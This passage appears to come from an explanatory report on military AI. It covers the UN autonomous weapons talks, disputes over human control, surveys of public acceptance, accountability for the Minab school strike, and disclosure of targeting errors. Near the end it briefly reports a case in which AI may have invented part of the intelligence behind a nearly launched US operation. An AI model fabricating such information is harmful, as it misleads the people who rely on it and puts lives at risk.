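| Modified weapons | Legal review of significant changes | No agreement, according to France and the United States |
| Making and transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States refrain, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Removed |
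| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not required by name | Added by July, then removed |

The new word order matters because "human" now describes only the judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach it to "control" as well, since a machine can also control a weapon. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy said people can exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", so the text doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. A rule that did require this would be hard to apply to the Phalanx gun.

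The loss of the four technical terms looks more serious. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft applied them to how the weapons operate and function. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records in den Bosch acknowledging that some delegations did not accept them as agreed terms in IHL. He tried to keep them by explaining what each meant in this context.

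Part of the idea survived in the adopted measures, which In den Bosch later said rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement covers some of what "predictability" means but not traceability, which concerns what happens after an attack. If a drone hits a bus, investigators need to find out which image or signal led it there. The US Senate committee's defence bill is stricter on this point because it would require records that show this.

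In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons over the choice between "shall" and "should", and left the matter to future negotiations. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the softer "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia said it would have welcomed text on the risk that such weapons end up in other hands.

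It is unclear exactly when the limit on changes to the mission disappeared. On the final evening, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph about mission parameters. If France's account is right, negotiators removed that limit or made it ineffective within the next few hours. The text would then lack one of the most useful rules in the December draft, because limits on area and time do little good if the drone can change them.

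### What a weapon "is capable of"

The group did agree on which weapons the text covers, and the United States counted this among its main achievements. The adopted text describes a weapon by what it "is capable of" doing. In den Bosch explained, in another UN transcript, that these words apply to the whole description. The group considered proposals to describe weapons by their purpose or primary function instead, but did not adopt them. A drone that can hunt launchers on its own would therefore count even if its makers designed it mainly for use with a pilot, so manufacturers could not avoid the rules just by changing a weapon's stated purpose.

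He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which sets the limit of the definition. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target, such as launchers, and the system works out which objects to attack, the definition covers the weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, which may have made the definition easier for the United States to accept.

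### Two more years

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, on 21 November, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open".

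Reports differ on whether this amounts to negotiation. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, describes it as opening formal negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Unlike in 2021, the experts have something to deliver and a deadline. But a state that doesn't want a treaty can spend the two years improving the document without ever intending to make it binding.

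ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles. They were in a minority. In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That number overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count, from the middle of the November conference. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members had supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. That is a majority, but the convention doesn't decide by majority vote.

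Supporters of a treaty argue that more discussion won't settle the open questions. Austria told the September meeting that separate national interpretations could undermine international law, and that only work towards a definite result would resolve these questions. South Africa also wanted a mandate to negotiate, but warned against moving the talks to another forum, because only a common forum brings together states with different security interests.

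The United States asked for time and proposed more meetings each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. A reasonable case for working slowly is that drone software changes within weeks, while a badly drafted treaty could last for decades. India supports further talks but worries that rules could obstruct legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

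### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. It said human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

This argument is partly right. IHL places its duties on people and states, so a commander can't blame the software. IHL also already forbids an attack like the one near Bakhmut if the attacker has no way to spare a soldier who surrenders. New rules on autonomous weapons wouldn't have corrected the database entry in Minab either.

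But lawyers disagree about what existing law demands. An attacker must aim at a specific military objective, and SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that some people think a class of targets can qualify. On that view, a commander who sends drones to attack "launchers" has done enough to specify the objective. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so a commander who knows there are launchers in the valley still hasn't verified the particular vehicle a drone is about to hit. Two armed forces that both want to obey the law could therefore build very different drones.

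States also have different obligations. Türkiye stated for the record that even where the adopted text uses "must", it applies to each state only to the extent of that state's existing duties. Türkiye, the United States and Israel have not joined the 1977 protocol that spells out many of the rules on targeting. The American delegation listed how IHL applies to these weapons among the subjects that need more work. The American position is more convincing as an argument for clarifying the law without a treaty than as a claim that the law is already clear.

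The ICRC wants two rules that go beyond existing IHL, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces or criminals could get them. The best counterexample is probably a strip of front line that civilians left long ago, but soldiers can surrender there too.

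The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The radar on the hill would qualify, but a person would have to choose the warehouse near Borysivka, which was military only through its use. Armed forces would lose some targets under this rule, but the software would be limited to a task it is more likely to do well.

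### Would a treaty bind only the scrupulous?

Sceptics' harsher objection is that law-abiding countries would give up a useful weapon while their enemies kept it. Russia already uses drones that can select their own targets, and Ukraine could hardly be expected to renounce them alone. The history of landmines supports the sceptics. Campaigners who lost patience with the CCW in the 1990s won a ban outside it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

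Amnesty International UK has nevertheless called for a similar process for autonomous weapons, citing the breakthroughs on landmines and cluster munitions. Willing states could move faster and write stricter rules, but the rules would probably not cover the countries that matter most. The CCW includes the major powers, but each of them can weaken the text. A treaty outside the CCW would restrain manufacturers and exporters in the countries that joined more than it would restrain Russia.

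The objection also depends on whether the rule puts the force that obeys it at a disadvantage. A ban on attacking people would deprive a force of a weapon that its enemy might use. A requirement to test drones against farm vehicles, or to stop them from leaving the valley, helps the force that obeys it, because its drones will hit fewer tractors and fewer of its own troops. States can accept rules like these even if they expect others to cheat.

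Cheating would be hard to detect before a drone is used, since a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance. Wreckage can provide evidence later, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Finding that a drone had no antenna doesn't prove what its software selected, but it is enough to justify questions that a treaty could oblige a government to answer. The December draft already included a call for states to investigate incidents that may have broken IHL, though only through their own internal mechanisms.

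Armed groups and criminals don't sign treaties, but governments can make it harder for them to get such weapons by controlling production and sales. That is a good reason to bring back the paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

### Software that only recommends

The texts cover only weapons that can select targets themselves, an ability that the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats as the core of the definition. They would therefore not apply to Lavender or Maven when people choose the targets. A state could adopt the December draft in full and still let its officers approve names after 20 seconds each. Yet the clause on automation bias would be at least as useful to those officers as to drone crews, because the officers' whole task is to judge what a machine recommends.

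SIPRI (2025) recommends that states consider whether decision support needs its own international process, and that they draw on lessons from the weapons talks about oversight and accountability. Separate talks could take another decade, while adding the subject to the CCW would give reluctant states more to object to.

For now, states rely mostly on non-binding declarations. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers decision support as well as weapons. Under it, states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, make systems auditable and train users to avoid automation bias. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover more than weapons. Before the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected the summit to produce were not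 enough.

Nobody can enforce such guidelines, as the campaign says, but armed forces can adopt them without waiting for Russia, and an ally can ask how a partner follows them before acting on the partner's target file. The answers would be more useful if the promises were more exact. The 2023 declaration calls for training against automation bias, but it doesn't specify how long a reviewer should have for each target or whether she must see evidence that the software didn't supply.

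## What does the public need in order to accept AI in war?

Before acting on another force's file, an ally can ask how that force checks its targets. Citizens rarely get an answer to that question, although the strikes happen in their name and with their money. Opinion research suggests that many people would accept a good deal of AI in war, but researchers have mostly not asked them about what went wrong in Gaza and Minab.

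### What people say they would accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, the month before the war with Iran began, so it can't show how Minab affected opinion. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the software did.

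| Role of the software | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses data | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Advises during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

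People in all nine countries rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was widest in Europe and narrower in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the software did more, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself came last in every country. Even so, only Britain's average for that system, 3.89, fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The question described a defensive system, and moral objections would probably have mattered more if it had described an offensive one.

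Of the three lethal uses, respondents found it most acceptable for software to identify targets for air strikes, which is roughly what Maven and the Gospel do. They may have imagined an analyst carefully checking each target. The six descriptions don't include how long a check takes or what evidence the analyst has, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept checks that take 20 seconds per name.

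General attitudes to AI predicted support for military AI better than anything else the researchers measured. Compared with otherwise similar people, those who rated AI's benefits for society one point higher on a seven-point scale rated military AI 0.45 points higher. A one-point difference in acceptance of military force was associated with a 0.17-point difference. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, though it clearly reduced support for the lethal autonomous system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps these people think their own side needs such a powerful technology, but the survey data can't be used to test this.

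Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were also more favourable to military AI.

If approval depends mainly on whether people expect AI to help the economy or the government, it is poor evidence of whether a particular targeting system is safe, and it could collapse for reasons unrelated to war.

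Jungherr and colleagues cite two studies that suggest what might change people's minds. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that some people object to autonomous weapons on principle, because no human makes the decision, while others object only if they expect bad results. Evidence of accuracy could therefore persuade people who care about results, but not those who object on principle. DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025) linked support for military AI to a sense of competition and to what an adversary does. A government could therefore gain support by pointing to an enemy's autonomous drones, without making its own any safer.

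### Popular, lawful and authorised

Public support in a survey doesn't make a strike lawful. Most people in a country at war might approve of an attack that IHL forbids. IHL also permits some weapons that most people dislike.

Legal compliance also offers less assurance than officials imply. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". But according to a CNN report on ABC17 News, the law makes commanders responsible for their strikes without setting explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. A commander could obey every rule about AI and still give reviewers too little time to find mistakes.

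A favourable poll also differs from consent through elected representatives, who can attach conditions and withhold money. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Senate failed to pass a procedural resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran. Failing to stop a war does not amount to approving how a force picks its targets. According to the article, if an administration disobeys a law, Congress can respond only through money, oversight and impeachment.

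Representatives also need to know what they are consenting to. According to The Atlantic, as retold by 72news.ru, a memo of 3 March ended Pentagon support for congressional trips to the region unless Hegseth personally approved them. The Pentagon refused to let Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, visit Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and refused base visits to Joni Ernst, a Republican. Murphy asked how Congress could decide whether to fund a war it couldn't see. The Pentagon has requested another $67 billion for the war.

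### A log can't answer for a strike

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the hill, the site turns out to be a weather radar, and two technicians die. The log records which picture the software used, what score it gave, and that she pressed "approve" after 11 seconds, so investigators can reconstruct the mistake. But the technicians' families still don't know who will explain it to them, apologise, or lose a job over it.

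In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. He thinks AI can improve traceability, since people under stress seldom record what they considered and rejected. He sees a log as evidence for holding a commander to account, not as an excuse for her.

A force can also have accountability without traceability. A general might take full responsibility for the technicians' deaths and resign, even though nobody can work out why the software chose the site. The families would know who was responsible, but the next officer would be just as likely to make the same mistake. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) warns that AI could make it much harder to find out what went wrong in a strike. She suggests keeping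 better logs of decisions, possibly using blockchain, which makes records hard to alter.

### Operator, commander, state and manufacturer

The officer answers for what she did with the time and evidence she had. If the photograph plainly showed a weather radar and she didn't look at it, her superiors can discipline her. A criminal conviction requires more. Bo explains that an attack that kills civilians is a war crime if someone wilfully directs it at them or launches it indiscriminately, and that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself. But a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attackers knew the risk and accepted it.

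Her commander answers for her working conditions, including the eighty files in one night and the decision to use software that nobody had tested on weather radars. Bo similarly argues that feeding a targeting platform outdated data would be a preventable failure to take precautions rather than a technical accident, because planners can choose which datasets the platform uses and can have it flag old information.

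A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the laws of war whether or not a court convicts anyone, and it owes compensation for them. This may be the most useful kind of responsibility for victims' families, because they don't have to prove what an officer knew or intended. But they may not find a court to hear the claim, since states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries over what their armed forces do in war.

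The manufacturer is responsible for what it promised and for faults it concealed. In the United States, a company usually has a defence against lawsuits if it built what the government specified and warned of the dangers it knew about. Palantir's position on Minab is that data quality was not its job. This argument would be harder to make after a strike if the contract named who must check for old data.

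Some philosophers and lawyers believe a gap in responsibility remains. They argue that if software learns to behave in a way nobody intended or could foresee, it may be unfair to blame any person, and there is no point in punishing the software. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes a related fear that AI will become a "permission structure" for killing that is possibly untraceable and likely unaccountable.

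Filler replies that any such gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He gives the example of the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because her job was to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. In the same way, a commander who uses software she can't predict is to blame for using it. But Filler also holds a commander responsible for civilian deaths if she refuses a carefully limited system that would have prevented them, just to keep her conscience clean.

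This is a convincing account of who should answer, but it covers less of the criminal law than it seems to. Under the criminal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are normally liable if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, since software can't commit one. The Navy can remove a captain without proving a crime. For most AI-assisted mistakes, losing a command or a promotion is therefore a more realistic penalty than prison.

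Blame is harder to assign when many people each did something small. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than one catastrophic one. The people who kept the database, reviewed the site, set aside the alerts and cut the civilian-harm staff can each blame someone else. Filler warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance, so that the blame falls on people below them. A force could make this harder by naming one senior officer, before a campaign starts, to answer for the whole target list.

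### Nine months after Minab

The Pentagon has admitted such mistakes quickly before. The Associated Press points out that the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021.

According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation also pointed to US responsibility (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Later that month, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said (Fox News, 2026, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

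Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Over the summer he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, that he didn't think "it was us", and that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but by early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike.

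Members of Congress have responded mostly by writing letters. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali report, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, covered Minab and a second reported incident, in which US forces called off an operation to intercept a target because AI may have invented part of the intelligence. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth to explain civilian deaths in Iran, according to 24sata's Croatian report *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*.

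Two clauses in the draft defence bills would go further. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) describes a Senate provision that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon releases certain information about its operations. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the House bill would give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. But the committee could still keep the report from the public, and the Pentagon can delay the deadline by calling the investigation "ongoing", as it did in October.

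On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so no witness had to answer for the strike.

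The UN fact-finding mission on Iran presented its findings a day later. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the investigators called the Minab strike an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. They considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target worse than negligence, because US forces acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". They also wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This account is hard to reconcile with what US officials have told reporters about an old database entry for a naval facility, and the Pentagon's own report could help resolve the discrepancy.

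Some lawyers are unpersuaded by the mission's reasoning on war crimes. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, rejects it while praising the mission's painstaking record of Iran's abuses. A war crimes charge is difficult to base on recklessness because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. What the commanders knew is also open to argument. The alerts they reportedly set aside are good evidence that they knew much of their data was old, but not that they knew this building might be a school.

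White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Her reply doesn't address the evidence. It is also hard to argue that the investigators favour Iran, because they accused its government of crimes against humanity and found that its security forces had killed protesters on a massive scale in every province (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

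Nobody has publicly answered for the strike yet. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The Hindustan Times suggests that the mission's findings could still support later cases in international courts.

### Fragments, satellite images and names

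Outsiders have established much of what the public knows about Minab. Zee News reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran doesn't possess. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, concluded from video and satellite images that a Tomahawk had hit the area. Together, these two independent sets of evidence made it very hard to keep blaming Iran.

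Responsibility for a second strike that day, which killed or injured 22 civilians at a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, is still disputed. The UN mission also held the United States responsible for this strike, but Central Command had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. If Central Command has flight or missile records that support this, publishing some of them would be more persuasive than repeating the denial.

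Iran's government also made the truth harder to find. It kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet, and families feared punishment for speaking out, according to the Associated Press. State media controlled most of the news about the victims. Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number 168, the official death toll, before any public list of names existed. Amnesty International accused the authorities of exploiting the families' suffering for propaganda.

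Suspicion was therefore reasonable at first. In March Fox News quoted Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, who pointed out that every casualty figure came from sources linked to the regime. She thought the number of graves didn't match the claims, and asked why 65 boys would have been in a girls' school. The Associated Press later described boys and girls studying in separate parts of the building. Airwars has since named 157 of the dead, including five parents who had each lost at least one child, and a list of names is much harder to invent than a total.

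AI now lets anyone make a convincing picture of a bombed school, and people who want to deny a real bombing can call the real pictures fake. Investigators can reduce both risks by looking for the original file, matching walls and roads in a video with satellite images, and comparing the result with fragments and witness accounts. Official material needs the same checks. If the senators' second incident happened as reported, information made up by AI got into US intelligence and nearly led to a military operation.

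These methods can show what hit the school but not why it was on the target list. A satellite image shows that a wall went up, but only the Pentagon can document who noticed the wall and what happened to the note about it. Outsiders know as much as they do because officials talked to reporters without permission. The public shouldn't have to depend on leaks, because leakers choose what to leave out.

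### What a government could publish

A government can disclose a good deal about its targeting without helping an enemy to avoid the next strike.

| Subject | What it could publish | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Review rules | Who must check a target near civilians, and what independent evidence they need | Exact response times and what drones do when they lose contact |
| Error rates | How often audits find wrong targets, and how many proposed targets reviewers reject | Which camouflage, sensor or terrain causes the errors |
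| Harm reports | The date, place, estimated casualties and state of the inquiry for each reported incident | Informants and methods of surveillance |
| Inquiry findings | What went wrong, who answers for it and what has changed | Names of junior staff, and weaknesses nobody has repaired yet |

Error rates are the hardest of these to produce honestly, because a force that investigates few strikes will find few mistakes. A random audit would help. Suppose a force has struck 13,000 targets, as the United States did in the first weeks of the Iran war, and independent reviewers examine a random sample of 400. If they find that 8 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, or about 260 targets. Allowing for chance, the true number probably lies between about 110 and 510. At four hours per case, ten analysts could finish the audit in four weeks. They would be unable to decide some cases,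 and the force should publish the number of those as well.

None of this would reveal to an enemy where the force will strike next. It would help people whose support depends on how well the weapons work, and give an ally more than a promise to rely on.

The Army has recently shown that it can release sensitive findings. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and their families have received the Army's nearly 400-page report, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). More than 50 pages are completely blank, and the Army removed many names. The Pentagon could release the Minab report with similar redactions, to the public as well as to the families.

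The Kuwait report also shows the risk of a force investigating itself. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, although the same document includes sworn statements in which some soldiers described shortcomings in the port's security. The parts that reporters could read contain no recommendation for discipline. In *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, several relatives told CBS News that they were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. A released report persuades people only if they trust whoever wrote it, so there is good reason to involve an inspector general or someone else outside the chain of command.

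### How much secrecy is justified?

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a force revealed that its software misses launchers under wet netting, the enemy would hide launchers that way. An enemy who learns that every target near a school gets an extra hour of checking may park launchers beside schools. The enemy can already guess at much of this, because the law's protection of schools is public, but a force can still keep the length of the check secret. It can also publish figures for a whole campaign some months later, when the software and the enemy's tactics have changed.

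Witnesses may also hide their mistakes if they expect their words to be published. The US Air Force deals with this by holding two investigations after serious crashes. One is a confidential search for causes, so people can speak freely, and the other produces a public report. The same arrangement would suit mistaken strikes, provided the military doesn't drop the public investigation.

Officials may also fear that admitting a mistake gives the enemy propaganda. Iran already had the ruins, the funerals and the number on the footballers' jackets to use, and the Pentagon's silence left it free to tell the story its own way. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the United States should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

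Secrecy about the main findings on Minab is especially hard to defend. Iran already knows which building the missiles hit and what kind of missiles they were. Learning that an analyst's note never reached the main database wouldn't help Iran shoot down an aircraft. If the same fault still affects other entries, the Pentagon could withhold the details until it has corrected those entries. The reported plan to delay publication until after the midterm elections had no military justification, since Iran would learn the same things from the report in October as in December.

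Some information, such as the error rate for a particular kind of sensor, will have to remain secret, but elected representatives and inspectors general with security clearances can examine it and tell the public whether the published figures are misleading. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. Democrats have promised intense oversight once they control both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). As chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Reed, who signed the September letter about Minab, could call officials to testify under oath, and the committee could subpoena the report.
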